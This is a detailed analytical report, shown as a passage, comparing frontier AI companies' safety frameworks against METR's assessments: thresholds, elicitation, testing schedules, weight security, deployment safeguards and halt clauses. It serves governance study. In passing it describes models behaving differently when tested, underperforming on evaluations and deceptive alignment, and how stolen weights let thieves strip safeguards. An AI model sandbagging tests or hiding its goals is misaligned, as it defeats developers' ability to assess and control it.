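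xAI might also argue that its safeguards need no trigger because they are always on. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the December version that followed the one METR marked, the company identifies critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, such as evading supply-chain controls or obtaining listed pathogens. Filters monitor conversations for these topics and block the answers. This is a real safeguard, and a developer that applies it to every model has less need to define when it should start. But the policy does not require the safeguards to get stronger as models do. The limit of 1 in 20 would be the same for a model far more capable than any that exists now.

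xAI's draft of February 2025 came closer to a capability threshold. METR reproduced its placeholder limits in March. Besides the 50 per cent limit for MASK, they included examples of 15 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory skills, and 30 per cent on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Those two benchmarks do test ability, although xAI would have used the scores to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, and a model can lower its score by refusing to answer.

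The quoted thresholds from the xAI policy that METR assessed in December 2025 include no such limits, only a plan to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. xAI's own December text still lists the virology test and Cybench, but sets no limit for either. METR credited xAI with capability thresholds in both editions, even though xAI dropped the example figures most related to capability.

Capability thresholds can be numerical, as in Magic's policy. If a Magic model exceeds 50 per cent accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, the company must add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned mitigations to its policy before substantial further development.

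In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with quantitative thresholds but observed that the company's policy did not specify how a breach would lead to mitigation.

By METR's own definition, xAI should not have the mark for capability thresholds. Its policy set measurable limits on how its models behaved and implied a capability level for cyberattacks, but attached no commitment to that level. Without the mark, xAI's total in the December table would fall from six to five, and eight of the twelve policies would count as having capability thresholds instead of nine.

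#### xAI's current policy

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, has neither of the numerical criteria. In form it is closer to a threshold policy than its predecessors were. xAI undertakes to review the "risk tiers" for each category of risk, and describes the evidence it weighs when deciding "whether a threshold has been reached". However, it doesn't state what the tiers or thresholds are.

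xAI has also changed its text on cyberattacks, dropping the comparison with a human professional. It now says that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful uplift in reconnaissance, exploit development and operational planning when software lets the models act over many steps. In response, it describes refusal training, moderation filters and monitoring, but it does not specify the level of ability at which it would add more safeguards.

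The old numbers measured behaviour, but outsiders could at least compare published test results with them. The current policy has no figures to check, and it doesn't describe a dangerous capability level as specifically as Microsoft's or Amazon's policy does. The case for giving it the mark is weaker than it was for the version METR assessed.

### Elicitation

A company can only compare a threshold with a test result, which reflects what the testers managed to get out of the model. If an attacker could get more, the company may conclude that a model is below the threshold when it is above it. Testers use elicitation to try to get as much out of the model as an attacker could.

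The invented biology model's grade can depend on how it is tested. If testers only gave it 100 restricted questions, it would decline to answer 97. Microsoft's low level includes models that do not respond to such questions, so careless testers could grade the model low instead of high. Even thorough elicitation can miss some of what a model can do, and METR quotes OpenAI's statement that it treats any one round as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

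Among the five companies, only Microsoft and Amazon have METR's mark for elicitation.

Under Microsoft's framework, testers may fine-tune a model to improve the capability being tested, optimise their prompts, connect the model to useful tools, or have several copies work together as agents. Microsoft also says that the resources used in testing should be extrapolated to those available to the people in the threat model, so testing whether a model could help a well-funded team of hackers calls for more effort than testing whether it could help an amateur. The 2026 version of the framework keeps these methods.

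Amazon gets the same mark for much less detail, a single sentence about "maximal capability evaluations". The aim is at least as ambitious as Microsoft's, but the sentence doesn't specify whether testers remove a model's refusals, which tools they give it or how much effort is enough, so two teams could follow it and get very different results.

xAI does not have the mark, which is consistent with its numerical criteria. Stripping out a model's refusals would defeat the purpose of a test that measures how often the model refuses. In its December 2025 framework, xAI recognised a related problem, that a model which can tell it is being tested may behave differently. Even so, it made no commitment to test a model with its safeguards removed.

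In the 2026 text, xAI goes further by promising state-of-the-art evaluations of capabilities, which "may include" adversarial testing and human uplift studies. Adversarial testing can get past refusals, and uplift studies can show how much a model helps people with a task. Because both are optional, xAI still has not committed to bringing out a model's full abilities.

Neither Nvidia nor Cohere has a capability threshold, so their testers cannot wrongly place a model below one. If either adopted thresholds, it would also need elicitation.

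### When companies test their models

A test result can go out of date even if nobody retrains the model. New tools or better prompting can bring out abilities that testers missed, and customers may be able to fine-tune the model. Testing only before release would also be too late in some cases, because a model may acquire a dangerous capability earlier in development, and someone could steal its weights from then on.

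METR looks for "concrete timelines" for when and how often a company must evaluate its models. It credits Microsoft and Amazon with setting them, but not xAI, Nvidia or Cohere.

#### Microsoft's two stages

Microsoft begins with what it calls a leading indicator assessment, which tests for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning, tool use and advanced software engineering, that tend to precede dangerous ones. Under the 2025 framework, Microsoft runs this screening test during pre-training (the first and main stage of training), after pre-training and before deployment, and then at least every six months. The repeat checks are meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

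If the screening shows "frontier capabilities", Microsoft carries out a deeper assessment, which includes elicitation and ends with a grade from low to critical.

Microsoft's way of deciding which models need deeper assessment has a weakness. In a footnote, Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond the frontier in most general abilities. Under a literal reading, a model that only matched its strongest competitors would not need the deeper assessment, even if those competitors were already dangerous.

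G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, uses a similar shortcut. It presumes that a model is below a threshold if the model scores lower than another company's model that evaluations have definitively placed below that threshold. This is safer than Microsoft's shortcut, which compares a model with the best available models, whatever their risk.

In 2026, Microsoft changed the timing of its screening, making it stricter in some ways and looser in another. It added a screening after post-training, the later stage when developers refine a model's behaviour. It applied the screening to models that fall under frontier AI laws and to existing models that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It also removed the footnote defining frontier capabilities.

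Microsoft has loosened its schedule for the deeper assessment. It used to repeat this assessment at least every six months, and now does so if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially. It still runs the six-monthly screening, but that measures general abilities, not the ability to help with a weapon.

#### Amazon's approach

Amazon continually evaluates new frontier models, including during training and before deployment. It tests deployed models again before any major update that could meaningfully improve their abilities. The passage METR quotes does not specify a fixed interval between evaluations.

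Suppose that a year after a model's release, users discover a prompting method that makes it much better at finding software vulnerabilities. If the model were Amazon's and had not been updated, Amazon's rule on major updates would not apply, and "ongoing" is too vague to determine when Amazon must test again. Microsoft's 2025 policy would have required a deeper assessment within six months of the last one. Its 2026 policy would require one only if the discovery counted as a material change, which is unclear because Microsoft's examples are changes such as significant fine-tuning or making a model available for fine-tuning.

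### Why xAI lost its timing mark and Meta gained one

In March, xAI's mark depended on one sentence from its draft, quoted by METR, which said the company intended to evaluate future models on its chosen benchmarks before public deployment. This was weak support because it stated only an intention and set no schedule for testing during training or after release.

In December, METR neither quoted that sentence nor listed xAI. xAI probably dropped the sentence when it finished the policy, since it does not appear in xAI's December 2025 framework, which carried over much of the August text. That version does mention reviewing benchmark results before deployment, and xAI could hardly apply a release criterion without testing a model first. But this only implies testing and does not give a concrete timeline, so removing the mark was reasonable.

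xAI has since changed its policy again. It now promises yearly risk assessments, requires evaluation before public release, and lists events that may prompt smaller tests in between, including a model update or a serious incident. Amazon has a mark even though it doesn't specify an interval, so xAI would probably regain its mark if METR assessed the new text.

Meta's gain seems to come from a change in how METR read the company's policy. In December, METR quoted a passage from pages 16 and 17 under timing that it had not quoted there in March. In it, Meta describes running an initial set of evaluations on a "first checkpoint", an early saved version of a model. If the model performs well enough, Meta tests whether it could enable one of the company's threat scenarios.

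The passage was probably in Meta's policy all along, because METR's other quotations from it, on thresholds, halting and elicitation, have the same wording and page numbers in both editions. Meta's mark is also generous, because the passage specifies when testing begins but not how often Meta will repeat the tests.

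## Security of model weights and safeguards on deployed models

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to keep the dangerous ability from both users and thieves. Deployment mitigations address users, who can only send the model requests, while weight security addresses thieves who could copy the model and run it themselves.

METR marks the two elements separately, and Naver has the mark for deployment mitigations but not for weight security. A developer needs weight security from training onwards, but needs deployment mitigations only once it releases a model.

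### Why safeguards depend on the weights

METR notes that deployment mitigations are effective only while the developer keeps the weights secure. How easily a thief can remove a safeguard depends on where it is. The examples in this table come from the five companies' policies.

| Safeguard | Where it is | How a thief gets around it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | In the weights | Fine-tunes the model until it complies | Microsoft, Amazon |
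| Removing harmful material from the training data | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Fine-tunes the model on the missing material | Amazon, Nvidia |
| A system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer | Outside the weights | Leaves it out | xAI |
| Filters on requests and answers | In separate software | Does not run them | Amazon, Cohere |
| Monitoring for abuse | In the developer's service | Does not use the service | Microsoft, Cohere |

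Missing knowledge is probably the hardest of these for a thief to undo, since they have to find the material first.

Some companies acknowledge in their policies that safeguards on deployed models depend on the security of the model weights. Magic writes that its safeguards generally work only if its models are securely in its possession, so it puts particular emphasis on security. G42 defines its deployment mitigations on the assumption that nobody has breached its development environment.

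If a user gets past a filter, the developer can fix the filter for everyone, but it can't fix a stolen copy of the model's weights. Microsoft calls securing its frontier models the first priority of its framework.

Users can copy a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means collecting many of the model's answers and training another model to imitate them. xAI is the only one of the five companies that addresses this in the security passages METR quotes. It tries to block large-scale extraction of reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before answering, and warns that these traces let others reproduce advanced capabilities quickly, with far less computing power than the original model needed.

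### RAND's security levels

How strong the security has to be depends on who might try to steal the weights. RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale in 2024 that defines each level of security by the attacker it should stop. METR quotes the definitions of levels 2 to 5:

| Security level | What it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
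| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions |

The institutions at the top of the scale would include the intelligence services of major states. SL4 should stop most of their routine operations, while SL5 should protect the weights even when stealing them is one of these institutions' top priorities.

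Google DeepMind uses this scale to match security to capability. It has a recommended security level for each of its Critical Capability Levels, which METR lists in the December edition:

| Capability | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | 2 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 2 |
| Accelerating machine learning research | 3 |
| Automating machine learning research | 4 |

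Security level 2 seems low for CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold describes a model that adds to expected harm at a severe scale by helping people with low to medium resources. RAND's level 2 is not meant to stop a cybercrime syndicate or a dishonest employee, and either could sell the weights or put them online.

The levels are also only recommendations. In the passages METR quotes, Google DeepMind can accept weaker security if it matches the security of similar models, or if the company decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It adds that the whole frontier AI field must take on level 4. This makes some sense, because a thief who can't get into one company can try a competitor with similar models, but it means Google DeepMind doesn't promise to reach level 4 alone.

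### Scaled and fixed security

Google DeepMind's approach is to strengthen security as models become more capable, which METR recommends in its background on weight security. The alternative is a fixed baseline that protects every model equally. A fixed baseline can be safe if it is high enough, and a company that protected all its models at level 4 would have little need to strengthen security further. But strict security slows down the company's own researchers, so a company with only one level is likely to choose one that suits its ordinary models.

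The table shows how the five companies compare, according to the texts that METR marked in December 2025.

| Company | What triggers stronger security | Attacker it aims to stop | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A high or critical risk rating | Most cybercrime groups and insiders at high; not specified at critical | Scaled |
| Amazon | A critical capability threshold | None named | Scaled, with one step |
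| xAI | Nothing | A motivated non-state actor | Fixed |
| Nvidia | Frontier capabilities, before deployment | None named | One step, possibly temporary |
| Cohere | Nothing | No level of attacker; lists threats such as phishing and insiders | Fixed |

#### Microsoft

Under its 2025 framework, Microsoft gives baseline protection to any model it screens. For a model with a high rating, it promises protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, which is close to RAND's security level 3. It limits who can access the weights, encrypts them and has testers simulate attempts to steal them. The promised security is stronger than the level 2 that Google DeepMind recommends for models that could help with CBRN weapons, although the two companies' thresholds aren't identical.

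Microsoft is vaguer about critical models. It promises the highest level of security but says that reaching it will take further work and investment. It expects to need measures such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. Bandwidth limits work because weights are very large files, so slowing the transfer gives security staff time to notice a theft. Copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second.

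#### Amazon

Amazon promises to apply security measures when a model reaches a critical threshold. These measures are meant to protect the model's weights and its guardrails, which an attacker might otherwise remove.

Amazon also describes the controls it already has on AWS, its cloud computing service. It trains models in isolated networks, encrypts their data and intermediate versions, and requires staff to log in with hardware security tokens from company-managed devices. These details are easier to check than Microsoft's promise to stop most cybercrime groups, but they don't show which attackers Amazon expects to stop. Because the controls are already in place, it is also unclear what Amazon would add for a model that crossed a threshold.

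#### xAI

In its February 2025 draft, xAI said it intended to implement security sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its Grok models. By August it claimed to have done so. METR marked xAI's policy as covering model weight security both times, so its table doesn't show that xAI had gone from planning this security to claiming it was in place.

If the claim is true, xAI's security is fairly strong. It would be roughly at RAND's level 3, since non-state actors include cybercrime syndicates, and xAI doesn't wait for a dangerous capability before applying it. But the claim doesn't cover attacks by states, and xAI has no stated plan to strengthen its security when a model becomes valuable enough for a state to steal. The passage METR quotes also offers no evidence for the claim.

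### Do Nvidia and Cohere meet METR's definition?

Nvidia's mark for weight security depends on one sentence in its policy, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025). The policy states that when a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, Nvidia will initially let only essential personnel access the weights and will ensure "rigorous security protocols".

This meets METR's definition, since limiting access helps keep unauthorised people from the weights. However, the policy does not explain what the protocols are or when the initial restriction ends. The threshold is also very high, because Nvidia defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models in existence. A model that only equalled them would not count, however dangerous it was. Nvidia also states that it is not currently developing any frontier models, so by its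 own account the sentence did not apply to any model it was developing.

Simkin and colleagues cite METR's 2024 comparison in a footnote to this sentence. Nvidia's staff therefore knew which elements METR was looking for when they wrote the sentence, so a brief match with the definition is less informative.

Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) lists more measures, but most are general company security, such as multifactor authentication, monitoring of staff devices and cloud systems, penetration testing (paying experts to try to break in) and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. The only measure specific to weights, mentioned in brackets, is that Cohere restricts internal access to unreleased weights even more strictly.

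That remark meets METR's current definition. Cohere would not have met the 2024 version, which tied security to capability levels, and Nvidia would have barely met it because it has only one trigger.

Cohere doesn't tie its measures to dangerous capabilities because, it argues, research on severe risks is immature. It says that studies of biological risk look at access to information but not at the other steps an attacker has to complete, and that they don't systematically compare language models with other sources, such as the internet. This is a reasonable argument against setting precise capability levels, but a weaker one against planning for stronger security, because a company can't recover stolen weights if better evidence of the danger arrives later.

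Cohere's risk assessment also depends on security. Cohere rates the likelihood of someone using its models to write malware as low because its business customers usually control what their employees do with company software, but those controls would not apply to someone who stole the models.

### How the five companies protect released models

#### Microsoft

METR quotes Microsoft's promise to apply safeguards so that a model's risk level "remains at medium". Microsoft can use any combination of measures to do this. It trains models to refuse harmful requests, monitors for abuse, and may first release a novel or advanced model to a small group of trusted users.

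A model can be rated medium even if it gives some help to an expert developing a known CBRN threat.

#### Amazon

Amazon's safeguards cover more stages of a model's life. The company removes data that could lead to unsafe behaviour, trains the model to behave as intended, and filters requests and answers. It also tries to make models resistant to malicious fine-tuning by customers, and has procedures for responding to incidents.

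Amazon then tests the model again with the safeguards on. METR quotes this commitment under halting deployment, but it also matters here because listing safeguards doesn't show that they work. Amazon's example of success is that malicious actors should be unable to reliably elicit the dangerous capability. Amazon doesn't define "reliably", so its testers have to decide how many successful attempts are too many.

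#### xAI

xAI looks for the critical steps in a harmful plan and tries to block help with those. A person making a biological weapon might manage nine steps out of ten with ordinary knowledge and still fail at the tenth. If xAI blocks help with the tenth step, it can let its models answer most other questions about biology. The company works with governments, testing firms and academic researchers, among others, to find these bottlenecks.

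The approach fails if xAI picks the wrong steps, or if an attacker can get past the bottleneck with help from somewhere else.

xAI also uses several layers of safeguards at each critical step. Suppose that two filters each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of requests get past both. If they fail on the same wordings, as many as 10 per cent do. Extra layers are therefore most useful when they work in different ways.

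xAI's deployment mark was weaker in March, when METR quoted only xAI's intention to design adequate safeguards and a table of placeholder limits.

#### Nvidia

METR bases Nvidia's mark on the company's narrow promise to limit users' ability to fine-tune frontier models without safeguards in NeMo Customizer, its tool for adapting models. This should make it harder to train a model on dangerous tasks or to stop it refusing harmful requests.

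METR quotes only part of Nvidia's policy. Simkin and colleagues also describe filters on a model's inputs and outputs, identity checks for heavy users, limits on how many requests people can send, and Garak, a tool that scans models for known weaknesses before release. But Nvidia doesn't require its teams to use a particular set of safeguards, because it considers that infeasible for so many different products. Engineers choose the relevant ones, with more oversight for riskier models.

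The policy also has a method for estimating how much a safeguard helps. Nvidia scores each hazard with this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is scored from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors is scored 0.5, 1 or 2. Higher scores are worse, so a hazard that is hard to detect scores higher than one that is easy to detect. The maximum is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

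In Nvidia's example, a model that can spread disinformation has an initial risk score of 49. Blocking toxic prompts, limiting requests and adding hidden watermarks reduce it to 5. The example can't be a real calculation, because no combination of the permitted values gives 49. The closest possible scores are 48 and 64.

Scoring risk before and after safeguards is a sensible idea, but Nvidia doesn't state how low the final score has to be for release.

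#### Cohere

In the passage METR quotes, Cohere lists blocklists, classifiers that detect unsafe outputs, filters against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), and human review. Cohere also lets customers choose between safety settings. For example, a school might allow its model to discuss violent historical events, while a large employer might block all violence and profanity.

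Cohere considers a model safe to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" from its earlier models, a standard it calls its "bright line". But a new model that refuses dangerous requests as often as the last one can still be more dangerous if its answers are better. Small regressions can also add up. If each release let through 5 per cent more harmful outputs than the one before, and Cohere considered that insignificant, the tenth new release would let through about 63 per cent more than the original.

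### How well the safeguards have to work

Four of the five companies have some standard for their safeguards, but only xAI's was numerical.

| Company | Standard |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | A risk rating no higher than medium |
| Amazon | Adequate mitigation, for example by preventing malicious actors from reliably eliciting the capability |
| xAI | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry |
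| Nvidia | None stated, although it scores the remaining risk |
| Cohere | No significant regressions from earlier models |

xAI's standard was the easiest to check, but the company had removed it by June 2026. It also covered only biology and chemistry, and the result depends on the questions in the test, since attackers may phrase their requests differently. Microsoft's and Amazon's standards are closer to what matters, which is whether the model still gives dangerous help, but they leave more to the judgement of the company's own assessors.

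Unlike any of the five, G42 sets a scale for safeguards similar to RAND's for security. At its second level, even a determined person should not be able to reliably get advice on CBRN weapons from the model. At its fourth and highest level, the safeguards should withstand concerted, state-backed attempts to bypass them. METR also quotes OpenAI's commitment to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, which would let the company identify any that are failing.

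### Why Cohere gained a mark

METR credited Cohere with deployment mitigations in its December 2025 edition but not in its March edition, although Cohere had not changed its policy. The December edition quotes a table row on deployment and maintenance that was already in version 1.0 of Cohere's framework, with the same safeguards. Cohere (2025) announced the framework on 11 February, and METR linked to the February file in its March edition. In March 2026, Cohere's web page *Industry-leading AI security and data protection* still described the framework as the first published version.

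METR therefore changed its reading, perhaps because it had overlooked the row in March or had thought that the safeguards didn't address dangerous capabilities.

The December mark is more consistent with how METR treated other companies. In March, METR gave the mark to Nvidia for a promise about future fine-tuning limits and to xAI for a plan with placeholder numbers. Cohere described filters it was already using, and several other policies recognise malware, one of the harms Cohere wants to prevent, as a threat.

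Nvidia's gains between the two editions are harder to explain. METR's index lists no revision to Nvidia's policy, but the document by Simkin and colleagues is labelled "Applicable from August 2025", five months after the March edition, so Nvidia may have made a revision that the index missed. This would not affect Nvidia's marks for weight security and deployment mitigations, because the sentences behind them are the same in both editions.

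### When developers give out the weights

METR defines weight security in terms of unauthorised access. Downloading weights that a company has published is authorised, so a company can be marked as covering weight security and still publish its models' weights. This matters most for Nvidia, which describes itself as a provider of open-source models.

Simkin and colleagues acknowledge "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" once people can download a model. When Nvidia runs a model on its own servers, it can record use, limit requests and filter inputs and outputs. For a downloadable model without a specific use, it applies its controls to the model and the training data, and describes known limitations in a document called a model card. Nvidia also offers its filtering software to developers, who can choose whether to use it.

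Nvidia adds, correctly, that downloadable models do not always carry more risk, because a weak model that anyone can download may be less dangerous than a powerful one behind filters. But the policy does not set a capability level above which Nvidia will keep the weights private.

Some of the other measures in the policy would also do little for published weights. Limits on fine-tuning in NeMo Customizer don't affect people who use other software. As a last resort, Nvidia would consider withdrawing or deleting a dangerous model, but this would not remove the copies that people already have. In its Open Model Agreement, Nvidia (2026) permits users to create and distribute modified versions of models released under that licence, subject to its terms.

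Cohere has a milder version of the same problem. It lets customers run its models on their own premises or in a private cloud, where Cohere has no access to their data or computing systems. When Cohere can see how people use a model, it watches for malicious requests and can revoke a user's access. In a private deployment, the customer is responsible for monitoring, and Cohere's role is to make sure the customer understands this.

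## Conditions for halting deployment or development

A halt condition is a developer's promise to stop if a dangerous capability emerges before safeguards and security are adequate. METR looks for two such promises in each policy, one to stop deploying a model and one to stop developing it.

In December 2025, Microsoft had both marks, Amazon and xAI had only the deployment mark, Nvidia had only the development mark, and Cohere had neither.

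### Why holding back a release may not be enough

Withholding a dangerous model from release keeps customers from misusing it, but it doesn't stop someone from stealing the weights or further training from making the model more dangerous. Employees can also keep using the model. Internal use matters most for a model that can automate AI research, because it would do that work inside the company even if it were never released.

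METR adds that developers can detect and address some risks only during training. Its example is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while secretly pursuing its own.

G42's policy sets different conditions for halting deployment and halting development. If G42 can't achieve the deployment mitigations that a model needs, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it can't achieve the necessary security, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. Similarly, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed Anthropic to continue training a model once its security was strong enough, even if safeguards against misuse by customers weren't ready.

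### The four parts of a halt clause

How tightly a halt clause binds a company depends on:

1. what triggers the halt;
2. what the company has to stop;
3. how much discretion the company keeps;
4. what allows it to start again.

A trigger can be a test result, such as the programming-benchmark score in Magic's policy. More often it is a judgement, such as a finding that the mitigations are inadequate, which is harder for outsiders to check.

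The policies aren't always clear about what a company has to stop. "Pausing deployment" could mean delaying a new release or withdrawing a model that people already use, and "pausing development" could apply to one model or to every model of similar ability. In the passages METR quotes on halting, only Anthropic explicitly promises to withdraw a released model.

A few words in a policy usually give the company discretion over whether to halt. A company that promises to stop when its safeguards are not "appropriate" also decides what is appropriate, and one that says only that it "may" pause has not committed to pausing.

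Conditions for resuming development are easy to overlook. Meta will stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it can't mitigate the risk. But in a passage that METR quotes under deployment mitigations, Meta adds that it will look for other barriers to a catastrophe, such as a step that attackers still couldn't manage. If it finds any, it will add new threat scenarios to its policy and assess the model again. Meta could therefore resume development because of such a barrier, even if its own mitigations are inadequate. This may be reasonable if the barrier is real, but Meta would judge that itself.

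### The clauses of the five companies

The table breaks down the clauses that METR marked in December 2025.

| Company | Trigger | What stops | Discretion | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | Decides what is sufficient | Mitigation practices have caught up with the risk |
| Amazon | A model is at a critical threshold and tests show that safeguards don't adequately contain the risk | Deployment | Decides what is adequate | It has added appropriate safeguards |
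| xAI | A model fails an acceptance criterion | Deployment, by implication | Little, because the limits are numbers | The model meets the criterion, by implication |
| Nvidia | "When necessary" | Development | Decides when a pause is necessary | Not stated |
| Cohere | None | Nothing | – | – |

Only Microsoft's clause covers both parts of the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model at all in the extreme case.

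#### Microsoft

Microsoft's 2025 framework, which the company has since replaced, covers halting in a single sentence. If Microsoft identifies a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk. The promise is firm, and Microsoft's aim of bringing every model's risk down to medium partly defines "sufficiently".

However, the sentence doesn't specify which development has to pause, so Microsoft could arguably stop work on one model and start training another that is just as capable. Anthropic closed this gap in version 2.2 of its policy by promising not to train any model with capabilities comparable to or greater than those of the model that needed better security.

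#### Amazon

Amazon's deployment clause is more detailed than Microsoft's. If tests of a model with its safeguards active show that the safeguards can't appropriately mitigate the risk, Amazon "will not deploy the model" until it has found and implemented better ones. An outsider could ask Amazon for the results of those tests.

Amazon doesn't promise to stop development, which leaves a gap in two of the situations its policy covers. One of its critical thresholds is for models that can fully automate AI research. Amazon could keep such a model off the market and still use it to build more capable ones, unless "deploy" includes internal use. The passages METR quotes don't make this clear. OpenAI, by contrast, explicitly applies its framework to significant agents that it deploys only internally.

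Amazon's clause also covers security failures. If Amazon finds that it can't protect a dangerous model's weights from a capable thief, its only stated response is not to deploy the model. But the thief could steal the weights without the model being deployed, and Amazon could continue training it, which would make the weights more valuable to steal.

#### xAI

xAI's deployment mark rests on the two acceptance criteria in its August 2025 policy, the limits on answering restricted questions and on lying. METR quotes no sentence in which xAI promises to withhold a model. But xAI describes the limits as criteria "for system deployment", which implies that it won't deploy a model that fails them.

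xAI's criteria work better as a halt condition than as capability thresholds because they measure how often a model answers dangerous questions. That tests the model's safeguards, and a halt condition has to stop a release when safeguards are too weak. The limits are also numerical, so xAI has less room to reinterpret them than Amazon has with "appropriately". The mark is reasonable, although xAI doesn't explain what it would do if a model failed after release.

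xAI gained this mark because it revised its policy. The draft that METR read for the March edition had only placeholder limits, and no model could fail a test with no pass mark. By August xAI had set two limits and linked them to deployment.

In June 2026, xAI dropped both of the limits that METR had originally used as evidence for xAI's deployment mark. xAI now promises to develop a model only if the risks are acceptable, a condition that also appears in the EU's Code of Practice. This promise strengthens xAI's case for the development mark, which METR has never given it.

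#### Nvidia

Nvidia's development mark is based on one sentence about early detection of risks "coupled with mechanisms to pause development when necessary". This doesn't meet METR's definition, which requires a commitment to halt if dangerous capabilities emerge before adequate mitigations. Nvidia mentions neither capabilities nor mitigations here, and it describes having a way to pause without committing to use it.

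The sentence doesn't get a deployment mark because it mentions only development. Pausing development would usually delay a release too, but Nvidia could still release an earlier version of the model or leave an existing one on the market.

Elsewhere in its policy, Nvidia says it would consider withdrawing or deleting a dangerous model as a last resort. This comes close to a condition for halting deployment, but considering an action is not committing to it, so METR was right not to give Nvidia the deployment mark. By the same standard, Nvidia should not have the development mark either. Removing it would lower Nvidia's total from five to four, and the number of policies counted as having conditions for halting development from eight to seven.

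It is less clear why Nvidia gained the mark. METR did not quote the sentence in March, so it may have overlooked it then or read it more generously in December. Nvidia may also have added the sentence in August 2025, the date on its policy.

#### Cohere

Cohere has no halt clause, but its launch standard requires that tests show no significant regressions from earlier models. If xAI's release criteria count as a halt condition, Cohere's standard arguably should too.

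The best reason is that xAI set fixed limits, while Cohere's limit can drift because the company compares each new model with earlier ones.

### How well the leading companies' wording supports their marks

METR credits both OpenAI and Google DeepMind with conditions for halting deployment and for halting development, as it did in March. Both developers have changed their wording since then, and some of the new passages METR quotes are weaker evidence of these conditions.

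#### Google DeepMind

METR credits Google DeepMind with both the deployment and development elements based on the same passage, which it quotes in full under each. Under that passage, once a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind will consider the model's risk acceptable for further development or deployment "if, for example", its deployment mitigations have reduced the risk to an appropriate level and its weights are secure enough.

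There are three problems with treating this as a commitment to halt:

- The conditions are only examples. Google DeepMind could find the risk acceptable for some other reason and still be following its policy.
- The passage covers only what happens when the risk is acceptable. It contains no promise to stop, pause or delay anything when the risk is not.
- The reasoning is partly circular. One of the considerations for deciding whether the risk is acceptable is whether mitigations have reduced it "to an acceptable level".

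One argument for crediting Google DeepMind is that a company that sets conditions for proceeding implies it won't proceed unless they are met. xAI's criteria earn a mark on the same reasoning. But Google DeepMind's criteria are not specific enough for a model to fail them, whereas xAI's were.

The version of the framework that METR quoted in March said that if existing mitigations might not be enough, the company's response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". A halt was optional in that version, but the newer passage doesn't mention one, and Google DeepMind still kept both marks.

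#### OpenAI

For OpenAI's deployment mark, METR quotes two passages about who makes decisions. In the first, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find that safeguards don't sufficiently minimise a risk, and can recommend better safeguards or other conditions for deployment. In the second, the chief executive, or someone they choose, makes all final decisions, including "accepting any residual risks".

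Neither passage commits OpenAI to withholding a model. Taken alone, they allow its leadership to release a model against the advisory group's advice. The mark is still justified, because METR's section on capability thresholds quotes a clear condition for halting deployment: "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" the risks are sufficiently minimised. The passages on decision-making show how much discretion OpenAI keeps in applying this condition, since the same leadership can decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

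OpenAI's previous framework left less room for accepting leftover risk. OpenAI could not deploy a model until mitigations had brought its risk score down to medium, and the rule did not mention accepting the risk that remained. An assessor could still be generous with the score.

OpenAI's development clause is firmer. Its Critical threshold is for capabilities that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. If a model reaches it, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the required standard. Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume development once it had described the safeguards, before building them. METR also quotes a sentence that requires safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risks during development, which closes most of this gap.

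OpenAI's trigger has become narrower, though. According to the passage METR quoted in March, the earlier version also applied when the company forecast that a model would reach critical risk. The clause METR quoted in December does not mention forecasts. Training can take months, so a rule that applies only once a model has a dangerous capability may apply too late.

#### A missing mark for Magic

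METR may also have missed a condition for halting deployment in Magic's policy. METR doesn't mark Magic as having one, but its section on deployment mitigations quotes Magic's commitment that, if evaluations reveal dangerous capabilities, mitigations "will be required in order to make our models available for wide use". Under this commitment, Magic can't release the model widely without those mitigations.

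The comparison credits Naver with a commitment for saying that it "should only deploy" AI systems whose safeguards have proven effective. Magic's promise is worded more strongly, so it should also count as a commitment if Naver's statement does.

### How Anthropic changed its halt conditions in 2026

Anthropic's marks were well supported when METR published them, but the company rewrote its halt conditions less than three months later.

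#### The old clause

Version 2.2 of the policy, the one METR marked, described the halt in more detail than Anthropic's original promise to pause. It applied when a model needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and Anthropic couldn't implement them immediately. The company would then:

1. use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights in an isolated network;
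2. if those weren't enough, replace the deployed model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if the problem was security;
3. pause the training of any model that was at least as capable until it had the necessary security.

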